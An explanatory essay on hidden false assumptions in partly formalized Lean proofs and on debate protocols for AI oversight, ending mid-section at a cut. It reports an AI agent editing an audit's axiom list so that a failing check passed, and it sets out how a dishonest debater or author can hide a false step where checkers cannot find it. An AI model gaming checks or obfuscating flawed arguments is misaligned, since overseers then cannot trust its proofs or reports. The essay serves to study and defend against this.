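# Obfuscated-argument risk in partly formalized proofs

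## Proof graphs, unchecked nodes and the obfuscated arguments problem

A partly formalized proof is a mathematical argument in which a computer has checked some steps, while the rest exist only in prose or in the published literature. Such proofs are common because a new theorem usually relies on older ones that nobody has yet written in a form a machine can check. A proof graph is a diagram of the argument. Its nodes are definitions and lemmas (intermediate results), and its arrows show which nodes a proof uses. A formal node is a lemma whose statement and proof are both machine-readable and have both passed the machine's check. An informal leaf is a node that the rest of the graph relies on but whose proof no computer has checked. An informal leaf supported only by a citation is called a literature input.

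AI safety researchers who had pairs of debaters argue in front of a judge found that a long argument for a false conclusion may contain only a few wrong steps, and that neither debater may be able to find them. They named this the obfuscated arguments problem. A proof graph with many unchecked leaves seems similar. It is also a long argument that nobody has read in full, so a false leaf might go unnoticed.

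### What the kernel checks

A proof assistant is software that checks a proof written as code and accepts it only if each step follows by fixed logical rules. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, together with Mathlib, a community library of machine-checked mathematics. As *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (Coretto, 2026) explains for newcomers, the mathematician writes the statement and the proof as code, commands called tactics expand that code into a full logical derivation, and a small program inside Lean, the kernel, verifies the derivation. A faulty tactic therefore does little harm, because the kernel checks what it produces. Using Mathlib likewise adds little risk, because the kernel has already checked every theorem in it.

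Coretto's example is the dominated convergence theorem, which lets a mathematician exchange a limit and an integral. In a paper, the phrase "by dominated convergence" is enough. In Lean, the user has to supply a dominating function and prove that it is integrable, that the bound holds, that the functions are measurable, and that they converge. A user who cannot supply one of these can instead add it to the hypotheses of the new theorem.

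"What the kernel certifies is a conditional," Coretto writes. The conclusion follows from the hypotheses in the statement, and the kernel does not examine whether those hypotheses are true. (It also cannot judge faithfulness, the agreement between the formal statement and the claim its author had in mind.)

### Blueprints and node status

Large Lean projects keep their proof graph in a blueprint, a document that links each prose statement to its formal counterpart and shows what is done. In *LeanArchitect*, Zhu, Monticone and colleagues (2026) trace the practice to Patrick Massot's tool leanblueprint. Contributors write the argument in ordinary mathematical typesetting, then use one command to declare the graph's arrows and another to declare each statement's status.

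Each lemma can carry two marks, one recording that its statement exists in Lean and the other that its proof does too. According to one project's instructions in the Zulip Chat Archive, the record of the Lean community's forum, the graph shows a lemma as unproved if it lacks the second mark. In the graphs of Zhu and colleagues, a blue node still needs a proof and a green node has one. A developer announced in another Zulip thread that nodes would turn a darker colour once all their dependencies were also formalized. An ordinary green node can therefore have a complete proof of its own and still depend on nodes that have not been proved.

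Contributors make mistakes when they set these marks by hand. Zhu and colleagues built LeanArchitect, a tool that reads the arrows and the status from the Lean code, and tried it on five large projects. It found missing arrows, unused nodes, and a lemma in a project on Brownian motion that the graph wrongly showed as unused. The automatic status is more reliable, but it only checks whether a node's Lean code contains "sorry", and counts the node as proved if it doesn't.

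### Three ways to leave a node open

Suppose the proof of a theorem Q needs a claim P that nobody has formalized. Lean gives the author three ways to continue without a proof of P.

| Device | How it looks in Lean | Does the axiom report reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | `theorem leaf : P := sorry` | Yes, as `sorryAx` |
| Declared axiom | `axiom leaf : P` | Yes, under its own name |
| Hypothesis | `theorem main (leaf : P) : Q := ...` | No |

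In Lean, `sorry` closes any open goal without a proof. The file still compiles, with a warning that is easy to miss in a big project. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, points out that the editor puts its double blue check mark next to a theorem even when a lemma it depends on still contains a `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` reveals the gap by listing every axiom a theorem relies on, directly or through other theorems. A clean report lists at most Lean's three standard axioms, which are harmless. If `sorryAx` appears, the theorem or something it depends on is unfinished.

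A declared axiom is a global assumption that any later proof may use as if it were a theorem. For example, the Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* declares a false statement as an axiom and derives 2 = 5 from it in one line. Lean cannot check whether a new axiom is true or consistent with the others. It can only track which proofs use the axiom and name it in the report.

If P is instead a hypothesis, it becomes part of the theorem's statement, and the theorem asserts only "if P, then Q". This adds no axiom, so the axiom report doesn't list P. Yakov Pechersky posted a very short demonstration in the Zulip Chat Archive (2022), a lemma that assumes 1 = 2 and concludes 3 = 4. Lean accepts the lemma, and its axiom report is empty. The lemma is correct because its assumption can never hold.

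A formalization of research mathematics can have a clean report and still depend on a good deal of unchecked theory. Jin (2026), in *A Lean 4 Verification Report for Completing the Arakawa-Moreau Conjecture*, describes the formalization of a paper in representation theory. The conjecture is that certain explicit elements generate the maximal ideals of a family of algebras. Jin's Lean file compiles with no "sorry" and no declared axiom. But it takes the algebras and the big structural theorems about them as parameters of its own theorems, rather than building the algebras from their definitions and proving the structural theorems. Jin notes that `#print axioms` certifies that the deduction depends only on Lean's logical foundations, but does not by itself certify that the external inputs are true.

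The result is a conditional formalization, a checked proof that the conclusion follows if a listed set of unproved statements is true. Jin claims no more than that, and grades each step of the paper by how much of it Lean checked. Some steps are pure Lean deductions. Others rely on a formula from the paper, a theorem from the literature, or an assumption that the abstract objects in the Lean file match the actual algebras. One early lemma has no machine-checked part, and later results assume its content. The file also has no single declaration for the paper's main theorem. It checks the new cases one at a time, and the step that combines them with the previously published cases appears only in the paper.

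By LeanArchitect's criterion, every theorem in such a file would count as proved, and the outside results would not appear as open nodes. A reader therefore has to read the theorem statements to find the leaves. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) states as a rule that the axiom report should always accompany the exact formal statement it belongs to. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026), on a result in quantum complexity theory, reports the same limitation from practice. The team turned an unproved classical premise into an explicit hypothesis, then relied on other automated checks and mathematical review to catch such assumptions. Mathematical review of Jin's file requires someone who knows vertex algebras.

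### Obfuscated arguments

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that a false claim is easier to attack than to defend. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested the method with human debaters and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

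In an obfuscated argument, as they define it, both debaters know that the conclusion is false. A small number of flawed steps makes the argument invalid, but neither debater knows where they are, and the argument is too large for anyone to find one by going through it. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument in which almost any step they check will be correct. The definition also requires that the honest debater cannot convince the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one, because the honest debater could win that way.

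Their illustration uses RSA-2048, a published number of 2,048 bits that is the product of two secret primes. The dishonest debater wants to show that it has no prime factors (other than itself, if it were prime), picks some number X, and offers a proof graph with two leaves:

- Leaf 1: RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
- Leaf 2: RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.
- Step: if both leaves are true, RSA-2048 has no prime factor.

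Taken literally, this has a loophole. One of the secret primes is smaller than the square root of RSA-2048 and the other is larger, so leaf 2 is certainly false if X is below the root, and leaf 1 is certainly false if X is above it. The loophole closes if both leaves are restricted to primes up to the square root, with leaf 2 covering X itself. Exactly one of the secret primes is in that range, and a number with no prime factor up to its square root is prime.

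The step is then elementary, and the kernel accepts it. In Lean, the two leaves could be hypotheses in the theorem's statement, and the axiom report would list no nonstandard axioms.

Yet the conclusion is false, and a computer can show this quickly. By Fermat's little theorem, if a number N is prime and a is not a multiple of N, then a raised to the power N − 1 leaves remainder 1 when divided by N. One such a that leaves a different remainder proves that N is composite, without producing a factor. So the honest debater knows that one of the leaves is false but not which one. Anyone who could always tell could factor N by putting X in the middle of the range, keeping the half with the false leaf, and repeating about 1,024 times.

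The example assumes that nobody can factor RSA-2048. In September, Ivezic (2026) reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that an Anthropic researcher had factored an 896-bit number. On 1 December, the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) still listed RSA-2048 as unbroken and estimated that it was about 35 billion times harder to factor. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. If those weaknesses make factoring easy, the example will need a different hard problem, but its structure will stay the same.

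The honest debater's argument also has two leaves, a lemma L and the claim that L makes the test reliable. The dishonest debater can reply that one of them must be wrong, without knowing which, and the judge in a debate then can't tell which argument to accept. Full formalization in Lean would separate the two arguments, because the honest debater can prove both leaves, and nobody can do that for the dishonest argument as long as the kernel is sound. But if the rules let both sides leave leaves unproved, the arguments look alike again.

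Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular example would defeat debate. A judge can probably see that checking a primality test is much easier than factoring, so failing to find a mistake is some evidence for an argument that rests on a primality test, but very little for one whose mistake could only be found by factoring. They expect less artificial arguments to be harder to tell apart, and point to incorrect proofs that people believed for years.

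### Honest error and deliberate concealment

A false leaf in a mathematical paper is usually an honest error. The author believes the lemma, or has misremembered the conditions of a cited theorem. In a small example, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 Pro draft a blueprint for a version of Taylor's theorem in several variables, with "sorry" in place of the proofs, and had another AI system, Aristotle, try to fill the gaps. After a round of revision, Aristotle had proved all but three nodes. The draft had systematically used the ordinary derivative in those nodes where it needed the derivative within an interval, and the lemmas became true only after the researchers corrected the statements by hand. This is only one project, but the mechanism looks general. False statements can't be proved, so the nodes that stay open after a serious attempt may well be more likely than average to be false.

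An author who knows that a lemma is false can hide it where nobody is likely to look, such as behind a citation to a long and difficult paper. An obfuscated argument requires less knowledge. In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, the author picks a sub-claim that would probably be true if the desired answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if that answer were wrong, assumes it, and repeats. The author ends up with useful false claims without knowing which ones they are.

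The Lean Language Reference similarly distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones that try to mislead, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. An incident in the MIP* = RE project gives some support for this classification. An AI agent added "sorry" to the list of axioms that the automatic audit expected, so that a failing check would pass. An audit caught the change fourteen minutes later, and the project recorded no other case. The audit had to withstand the edit whether it was deception or just a shortcut to a passing test.

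The Lean documentation recommends the tool comparator for untrusted proofs. The user writes the theorem statement in a trusted file, and comparator checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement. A proof with an extra hypothesis slipped in would fail this check. But if the user has agreed to the hypothesis because it is a well-known result from the literature, the proof passes and the hypothesis remains an unchecked leaf.

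Once the kernel has checked the arrows and the formal nodes, an error in the reasoning can only be in a leaf. This may save a reader from checking hundreds of pages of a long proof, but it saves almost no work in the RSA-2048 graph, where the checked step is trivial and all the difficulty is in the leaves. Does checking the arrows and most of the nodes help if the flaw is in a leaf, and does the answer change if somebody put it there on purpose?

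## The chance that one false leaf escapes

Checking the arrows and most of the nodes greatly reduces the risk from honest mistakes, by an amount that can be estimated roughly with simple probability. It helps far less against a flaw deliberately placed where nobody would check.

### The bound on a conditional theorem

Suppose a proof graph has m informal leaves, H1 to Hm, and the kernel has accepted everything else. The kernel has then verified one conditional statement: if H1 to Hm are all true, the conclusion C is true. So C can be false only if at least one leaf is false. Write εi for the probability that leaf i is false. Then

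P(C is false) ≤ P(at least one leaf is false) ≤ ε1 + ε2 + … + εm

The sum on the right is the union bound: the chance that at least one of several errors occurs is never more than the sum of their separate chances, however the errors are related. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits the general result, for any valid argument with uncertain premises, to Patrick Suppes in 1966.

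If the errors are independent and every leaf has the same chance ε of being false, all m leaves are true with probability (1 − ε)^m. With 20 leaves and an illustrative 1% chance of error in each, the chance of at least one false leaf is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, and the union bound gives 20%. One percent may be too low for cited theorems. AI audits for *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) found that 7 of 50 papers had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false as stated. A Lean hypothesis that lacks a trivial assumption is false, even though a human reader would fill in the assumption without noticing.

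At the same error rate, a proof made of 400 unchecked lemmas has a 98% chance of containing at least one false lemma, so even 18% is a big improvement.

If a leaf is false, the conclusion C may still be true for some other reason. The conditional theorem is still correct, but its hypotheses can't all be proved, so it can't be used to establish C. The 18% is therefore the chance that the proof fails to support C, and the chance that C is false is probably smaller.

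The bound also improves if the argument doesn't need every leaf. The logician Ernest Adams weighted each premise by how essential it is. In the encyclopedia's example, the premises p, q, r and s have doubts of 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11, and the conclusion is "p, and either q or r". The plain sum is 9/11. The argument never uses s, so s gets weight zero. It needs only one of q and r, so each gets weight one half. The weighted sum is 3/11.

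A second line of argument helps even more. *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* (Viteri and DeDeo, 2020) compares one long chain of steps with two independent chains half as long, either of which is enough. If each leaf has a 1% chance of failing, a single chain of 20 leaves fails 18% of the time, while two independent chains of ten leaves both fail about 0.9% of the time. To get this benefit in Lean, an author has to prove the theorem twice, with a different list of hypotheses each time, because a single theorem with 20 hypotheses needs all 20.

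*The LeBrun–Salamon Conjecture Is True in Dimensions up to 56* (Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues, 2026) is a real example. The conjecture is that the known symmetric examples of positive quaternionic Kähler manifolds, a class of curved spaces, are the only ones. The paper's Lean formalization has about 240,000 lines and takes 16 literature inputs as hypotheses, or 17 in the two highest cases. An earlier version took 48, and an audit found that two of those were wrong. One was a correct formalization of an error in the literature, and the other did not match its source. So ε has to cover mismatches between a source and its Lean version as well as errors in the source itself.

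If leaves are false at a rate of 2 in 48, a set of 17 unaudited leaves would have about an even chance of containing at least one false leaf. The remaining 17 have been audited, so their rate should be lower, but nobody knows by how much.

### Shared sources and shared authors

The formula (1 − ε)^m assumes that errors are independent, and in practice they often aren't. For a given ε, clustered errors make it less likely that any leaf is false, but more leaves are false when one is. Suppose all 20 leaves cite the same book, and there is a 1% chance that a mistake in an early chapter makes them all false. The chance of at least one false leaf is then 1%, rather than the 18% that independent errors would give.

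*PaperFormalizer* (2026) gives an example of clustered errors. It describes an AI pipeline that turns a paper into a proof graph, looks for errors and then formalizes the result. Its developers ran it on one of their own statistics papers, on the effects of a treatment under extreme conditions. Five of the seven results were false as printed. The pipeline traced the errors to two roots, a formula for the treatment effect and a lemma about a rate of convergence. In a counterexample, the formula gives 3/2 where the true effect is 3/4. The other three false results relied on the formula and inherited its error, although their proofs also had separate mistakes.

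An author's misunderstanding, like a shared source, can lead to related errors in several leaves. In the Taylor's theorem blueprint that GPT-5 Pro drafted, the three nodes that stayed open all used the wrong kind of derivative. Someone who finds one false leaf should probably check the same author's other leaves next.

If several results inherit one error, the bound should count it once. *Towards a Bridge Layer Between Bibliographic and Formalized Mathematical Knowledge* (Mayeux, 2026) proposes this as a scoring rule for a database of formalized papers, assigning the doubt only to the cited statement. In one paper that Mayeux scored, a printed proposition turned out to be open. Only that proposition counts as uncertain, and the three later statements that depend on it count as certified implications.

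Dependence can also make a false leaf more likely than the formula suggests. In the RSA-2048 argument, exactly one of the two leaves is false. Someone who can't tell which might give each a 50% chance of being false. Treating the errors as independent, they would compute a 75% chance that at least one is false, when the true figure is 100%. Similarly, if exactly one of 20 leaves is false and nobody knows which, each looks 5% likely to be false. The independence formula then gives a 64% chance that the argument fails, although it is certain to fail. The union bound gives the correct figure here, since 20 times 5% is 100%.

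An obfuscated argument has a false conclusion, so at least one of its leaves must be false, however plausible each looks separately. A reader who judges each leaf by its own plausibility, without using what is known about the conclusion, will underestimate the total risk.

### Random and chosen placement

Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a graph has 400 nodes, of which 380 are formal and 20 are leaves, and that one node is flawed, meaning it doesn't follow from the nodes it uses. If the flaw is equally likely to be at any node, there is a 95% chance (380/400) that it is at a formal node, where formalization catches it because there is no proof of that node for the kernel to accept. With two randomly placed flaws, the chance that at least one escapes is about 10%.

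If the author puts the flaw in one of the 20 unformalized leaves, formalization never catches it. The kernel accepts every formal proof, including the proofs of any false lemmas that depend on the flawed leaf, because it checks those lemmas assuming the leaf is true. Formalizing 399 nodes instead of 380 doesn't change this if the flaw is in the one that remains.

To hide a false leaf on purpose, an author only has to predict which nodes will stay unchecked, which is often easy. For example, a lemma from a subject that Mathlib doesn't cover will almost certainly enter as a literature input. The author would lose this advantage if someone else picked the leaves to formalize at random after the graph was fixed, but they could only pick from leaves that somebody is able to formalize.

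Barnes and Christiano's recipe for obfuscated arguments also works in partly formalized proofs, because claims that are hard to settle are the most likely to remain leaves. The person using the recipe doesn't know which claims are false.

### When the open lemmas are the ones that resisted proof

False lemmas can also collect among the leaves without any bad intent. Suppose a project has 400 lemmas, four of them false, and an AI prover formalizes 98% of the true lemmas and none of the false ones. About 8 of the 396 true lemmas remain open, along with all 4 false ones. About a third of the open lemmas are then false, compared with 1% of the original list.

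In general, if a share ε of the lemmas is false and the prover succeeds on a share s of the true ones, the false share among the open lemmas is

ε / (ε + (1 − ε)(1 − s))

The better the prover, the more suspicious an open lemma becomes:

| Share of true lemmas the prover formalizes | Lemmas left open | Share of open lemmas that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 202 | 2% |
| 90% | 44 | 9% |
| 98% | 12 | 34% |
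| 99.9% | 4 or 5 | 91% |

*Illustration: 400 lemmas, 4 of them false.*

The prover has added no errors, and it has cut the list that people need to read from 400 lemmas to 12, which is very useful if they read it. The danger is that someone sees that 97% of the project is formal, assumes that the last 12 lemmas are as reliable as the rest were at the start, and accepts them. Assuming a 1% chance of error per lemma, that person would estimate an 11% chance of at least one false leaf, when in this example the chance is 100%.

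The calculation applies only to lemmas left open after attempts to prove them failed, as with the three nodes in the Taylor's theorem blueprint. Other lemmas are open because nobody tried to formalize them. Daura Serrano and colleagues kept literature inputs because Mathlib's coverage of differential and algebraic geometry is still quite incomplete and a full formalization was beyond their resources. *PaperFormalizer* usually leaves cited results as assumptions at the planning stage, before any prover has attempted them, because of the cost. An open leaf of this kind is no more likely to be false than any other cited theorem.

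Some projects fall in between. After the audit, Daura Serrano and colleagues removed literature inputs one at a time by proving them in Lean, until 17 were left. If the team stopped because those 17 needed too much new theory, their remaining open is weak evidence that any of them is false. It would be stronger evidence if an AI agent had made a serious attempt at each and failed. A project could show which case applies by recording, for each leaf, whether anyone tried to prove it and how far they got.

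### Spot checks by an imperfect reader

Suppose one of m leaves is false. A reader picks k of them at random and recognizes a false leaf with probability d when reading it. The chance of finding the flaw is

d × k/m

If f leaves are false instead of one, the chance of finding at least one is approximately 1 − (1 − dk/m)^f.

For a realistic d, there is a measurement in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which tested AI verifiers on mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error. With eight runs per paper and the findings pooled, the verifiers still missed about 40% of the known errors. They also reported several errors per paper that matched none of the known ones. Finding a mistake in a proof is not the same task as judging a cited statement, but it suggests trying d = 0.6:

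| Leaves read, out of 20 | Chance of finding the one false leaf | Chance that some leaf is still false after a clean check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 18% |
| 5 | 15% | 16% |
| 10 | 30% | 13% |
| 20 | 60% | 8% |

*Illustration: d = 0.6. The last column starts from an independent 1% chance of error in each leaf.*

Reading five leaves and finding no errors hardly changes the estimated risk. Reading all 20 and finding none cuts it by more than half, and after that only a better reader or a second, independent one can reduce it much further.

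Independent checks are hard to get from AI readers. A reader who caught half of all errors at each attempt, independently, would miss only 1 in 256 after eight attempts, which is far below 40%. Either a single run catches very little or the runs tend to miss the same errors, and there is evidence that different models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Random picks among the three wrong answers would have agreed a third of the time, but two closely related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. Agreement tended to be higher for models from the same developer and for more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

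The Colombian study also compared ways of combining models. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. On a legal question, nobody can tell which model is right without already knowing the answer. In mathematics, a reader who finds a counterexample to a leaf has refuted it, even if 14 others accepted it. A project that uses many AI readers should therefore collect their objections instead of counting votes, though somebody then has to sort the real objections from the false alarms.

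The analysis so far treats d as an average over accidental errors. An author who plants a flaw deliberately will put it in a leaf where d is close to zero. For example, nobody can recognize the false leaf in the RSA-2048 graph, so reading both leaves doesn't help, even though k equals m.

Barnes and Christiano similarly think that judges in a debate can trust an argument only if random checking would find a flaw in it, either because the argument is small or because it stays correct unless it has many flaws. Suppose a reader checks 20 of 1,000 leaves and recognizes a false leaf 60% of the time when checking it (d = 0.6). If one false leaf makes the argument fail, the reader finds it 1.2% of the time. If the argument fails only when 100 leaves are false, the reader finds at least one of them about 71% of the time. Debate theory formalizes this robustness as stability, a bound on how much small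 doubts about the parts can change the conclusion. A theorem that needs all 20 of its hypotheses is as fragile as possible, because any one false hypothesis makes the argument fail.

### Confidence that flows back from consequences

Mathematicians don't usually assess a proof by multiplying error rates. If they did, they could hardly believe any long proof. At one error per thousand steps, a proof of 700 steps is more likely than not to contain an error. This problem goes back to David Hume. Viteri and DeDeo (2020) offer an explanation of how people become certain anyway in *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs*, the later version of their paper. In their account, confidence runs in both directions along the arrows of the graph, so a lemma gains support from the results it depends on and from plausible results that depend on it.

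Their model borrows the mathematics of magnets, where each atom tends to line up with its neighbours. Every claim in the proof graph is, at any moment, either believed or disbelieved by an imaginary reader. The simulation works as follows:

1. Start with a mild bias towards belief, for example a 75% chance that the reader believes any given claim.
2. Pick a claim and look at its neighbours, meaning the claims it uses and the claims that use it.
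3. If changing the reader's mind about the claim would bring it into line with most of its neighbours, change it. If not, change it only with some probability, which gets smaller as the connections get stronger.
4. Repeat until the reader has looked at each claim about ten times, and measure how often the reader believes each one.

In the long run, a pattern of beliefs t has a probability proportional to exp(β Σ Jij ti tj), where Jij is nonzero if claims i and j are connected and β is the strength of a connection. This strength corresponds to an error rate of ε = 1/(1 + e^(2β)) per step, so an error rate of 1% means β is about 2.3.

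Viteri and DeDeo ran the model on the graphs of 48 proofs in Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and on five graphs of human texts, including Euclid's *Elements* and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Coq graphs had between 40 and about 175,000 nodes. At an error rate of 1% per step, belief in the final theorem was above 0.99 for 36 of the 48 Coq proofs and above 0.999 for nearly half of them. It was above 0.999 even for Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, whose graph has nearly 29,000 nodes. By the independence formula, a chain of that length would almost certainly contain an error.

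As the error rate falls past very roughly 10%, belief jumps from uncertainty to near certainty. One claim's influence on another weakens with every step along a path, but in these graphs the number of separate paths grows quickly enough with distance to make up for this. The jump can't happen in a simple chain or in a graph that branches like a tree. Belief in Wiles's theorem reached only 0.941. The proof's text leaves out many references to common lemmas, so its graph has fewer paths.

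The model describes what a reader believes, and its rule doesn't depend on whether a claim is true. It therefore gives no reason to think that the estimates based on (1 − ε)^m are much too pessimistic. If a reader believes all five neighbours of a claim, then at the 1% error rate the rule gives a chance of about one in ten billion that the reader will doubt the claim when considering it, whether or not the claim is true. Viteri and DeDeo note that a proof with a logical error may still lead to many reasonable conclusions and so convince mathematicians of something false. All 48 Coq proofs are correct, and Viteri and DeDeo write that testing whether false proofs look different would take a parallel collection of invalid ones.

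A sound version of the argument relies on consequences of the leaf that somebody can check by other means. Suppose the leaf has a 1% chance of being false, and let r be the chance that a consequence would be true even if the leaf were false. Each successful check multiplies the odds that the leaf is false by r. Confirming ten independent consequences with r = 1/2 reduces the chance that the leaf is false from 1% to about one in 100,000. This is a good reason to trust an old theorem that people have used in many areas.

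The result depends heavily on the consequences being independent. If all ten share an assumption, so that they are all true or all false together, they count as one check, and the doubt falls only to 0.5%. In the statistics paper that PaperFormalizer examined, the theorem and the two lemmas that relied on the false formula were consistent with one another because they shared its error. A consequence also doesn't help if the leaf is the only reason to believe it, and a new proof may well have many such consequences.

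The argument fails completely against deliberate errors. An author can pick a false leaf whose testable consequences are all true, so that r is 1. The RSA-2048 leaves have this property. For example, if the number has no prime factor below X, then 3, 5 and 7 don't divide it, which is true. Anyone can confirm millions of such consequences without learning whether the leaf is false.

The leaves of a partly formalized proof are also unlikely to benefit from the many paths in Viteri and DeDeo's graphs. Viteri and DeDeo found that belief in the final theorem was lower where the nodes just below it had few connections, and they called these nodes dangling assumptions. A result from the literature that the proof uses once, near the end, is such a node. Its own proof in the literature has many connections, but that proof isn't in the graph.

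Many of the paths may also have little to do with mathematics. In *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) mapped 308,129 declarations in Lean's library and 8.4 million arrows between them. Lean had inserted 74% of the arrows automatically. The second most used declaration, with 69,580 uses, is the rule that everything equals itself. Viteri and DeDeo built their Coq graphs from the syntax of the code, so those graphs may be similar. If they are, part of the model's certainty comes from claims that share basic vocabulary, which gives no real support to a cited theorem in geometry.

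Daura Serrano and colleagues rely partly on backward confidence for their own formalization. They argue that a remaining error would have to allow "a massive body of normal-looking mathematical deduction" from wrong inputs or definitions, which they consider no more likely than an error in their informal proof. Such a body of deduction is reasonable evidence against crude errors, such as two hypotheses that plainly contradict each other. It is weaker evidence against subtle errors, because the two wrong inputs had also supported a normal-looking development, and they say it would have been hard to derive a contradiction in Lean even after they found those inputs.

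An AI agent spent several hours trying either to refute one of the two inputs or to prove the conjecture in quaternionic dimension 15, which the authors believed was out of reach. A proof in dimension 15 would have been a sign that some hypothesis was too strong. The agent didn't find one, but it found the errors in both inputs while trying.

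## What debate theory proves about hidden flaws

Debate is based on the idea that someone who can't find a flaw by reading may still learn about it from an opponent who wants to expose it. Since 2018, computer scientists have proved several theorems about when debate works. The theorems are about arguments in general, but they fit proof graphs well because a proof graph already consists of small claims and steps that combine them.

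### Recursive debate with unlimited debaters

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. In its recursive form, one debater makes a claim and splits it into subclaims that together imply it. The opponent picks a subclaim to dispute, the first debater splits that one, and they repeat this until a claim is small enough for the judge to settle. With two subclaims per claim and ten levels, the argument has 1,024 smallest claims, and the judge looks at only one.

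One answer is enough only if the opponent always picks a false subclaim when there is one. The 2018 proposal assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, so an honest opponent can always tell which subclaims are false. Under that assumption, a judge with limited time can decide every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, even if the computation takes exponentially long.

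The judge also has to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol for questions that a logic circuit can answer. One debater writes down the value of every gate in the circuit. The opponent names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs, and the judge reads that name and three values. For a circuit with about a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits.

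Real debaters have limited computing power, and recursive debate then breaks down. An opponent who could factor RSA-2048 would know which leaf of the dishonest argument to dispute, but a real one has to guess. Barnes and Christiano show in pure logic how far a dishonest debater can take this. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that nobody can settle and asserts two things:

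- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these is false. The debater then defends each of them in the same way, using a new unsettled statement each time. To defend A, for example, they assert "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A". Exactly one of the four resulting claims is false, whether or not the unsettled statements are true. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false. If each unsettled statement was as likely to be true as false, the false claim is equally likely to be any of the 1,024.

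The steps that combine these claims are elementary logic. Lean would accept the whole tree as a conditional formalization of F with 1,024 hypotheses.

### What limited debaters can establish

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater could verify with its own computation. For debaters that run in polynomial time, these are the conclusions in the complexity class MA.

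The letters stand for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin has unlimited power and hands Arthur a written proof of polynomial length. Arthur doesn't trust him. He has polynomial time to check the proof, and he may flip coins, for example to choose which parts to test. A yes-or-no question is in MA if it meets two conditions:

- If the answer is yes, there is a proof that Arthur accepts with probability above 2/3.
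- If the answer is no, Arthur accepts any proof with probability below 1/3.

Arthur can repeat the check to make mistakes as rare as he likes. A fully formalized proof is an especially simple case because the kernel checks it without randomness.

The move from PSPACE to MA is a big loss because somebody has to be able to write the argument down. In PSPACE, the argument could be exponentially long, since the debaters only had to unfold the one path in dispute.

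### Writing the whole argument out

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, accept this limit and build a protocol around it:

1. One debater writes out the whole argument in steps that the judge could settle.
2. The opponent reads it and points to a step that is wrong, if there is one.
3. The judge checks only that step.

The opponent never has to solve a hard problem, because the opponent can check any step simple enough for the judge to check. The honest debater's work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the argument, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments does not depend on the argument's length. Obfuscation fails because it depends on claims whose truth is unclear to both sides, and a fully written argument has none. In the RSA-2048 example, the dishonest debater would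 have to write out a division by every candidate prime.

This requires the same of an author as full formalization does. But debate relies on a competent opponent, who wants to win, to find the error, while the kernel checks every step without one. Unlike the kernel, debate can handle steps that only a person can judge, such as whether a medical study has a clear methodological flaw.

Human judges are also inconsistent, which matters for proofs in prose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the effect with a number K, which bounds how much the final verdict can shift when the judge's answers on single steps become slightly less reliable. Their protocol for inconsistent judges needs a number of judgments that grows as K². If an argument needs all of its T steps, K is about T, so the protocol needs on the order of T² judgments. Having the judge read all T steps would take less work. Formal steps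 don't require these extra judgments because the kernel gives the same answer every time.

A proof that relies on results from the literature does not meet the demand that the author write everything out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a follow-up post on the doubly-efficient protocol, considers AI debaters who can solve a problem in a short series of steps that a human can't judge. The version that a human could judge may be too long for anyone to produce. If the debater writes the short version and expands only the step that the opponent disputes, the debater can answer the steps so that exactly one answer is wrong and neither side knows which. A cited theorem in a proof graph is a step of this kind if the people involved can't check its proof themselves.

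The post also proposes a test for such debaters. The opponent multiplies two primes it chose and asks a fresh copy of the first debater about the factors of the product. If the copy again claims that a range contains no factors, and the opponent knows it contains one, the opponent can prove that the copy is lying. The equivalent for a partly formalized proof would be to mix known-false lemmas in with the real leaves and see whether the prover vouches for them too. This works only if the prover can't tell the fakes from the real ones. For some problems, such as certain puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, fakes with known answers are too hard to make.

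### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) returned to recursion but gave the opponent, now called the estimator, an easier job. The estimator only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, without finding the flaw. The other debater, the prover, must then show where those probabilities are wrong. If neither side knows where the flaw is, the prover is now at a disadvantage.

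A debate with d levels goes as follows:

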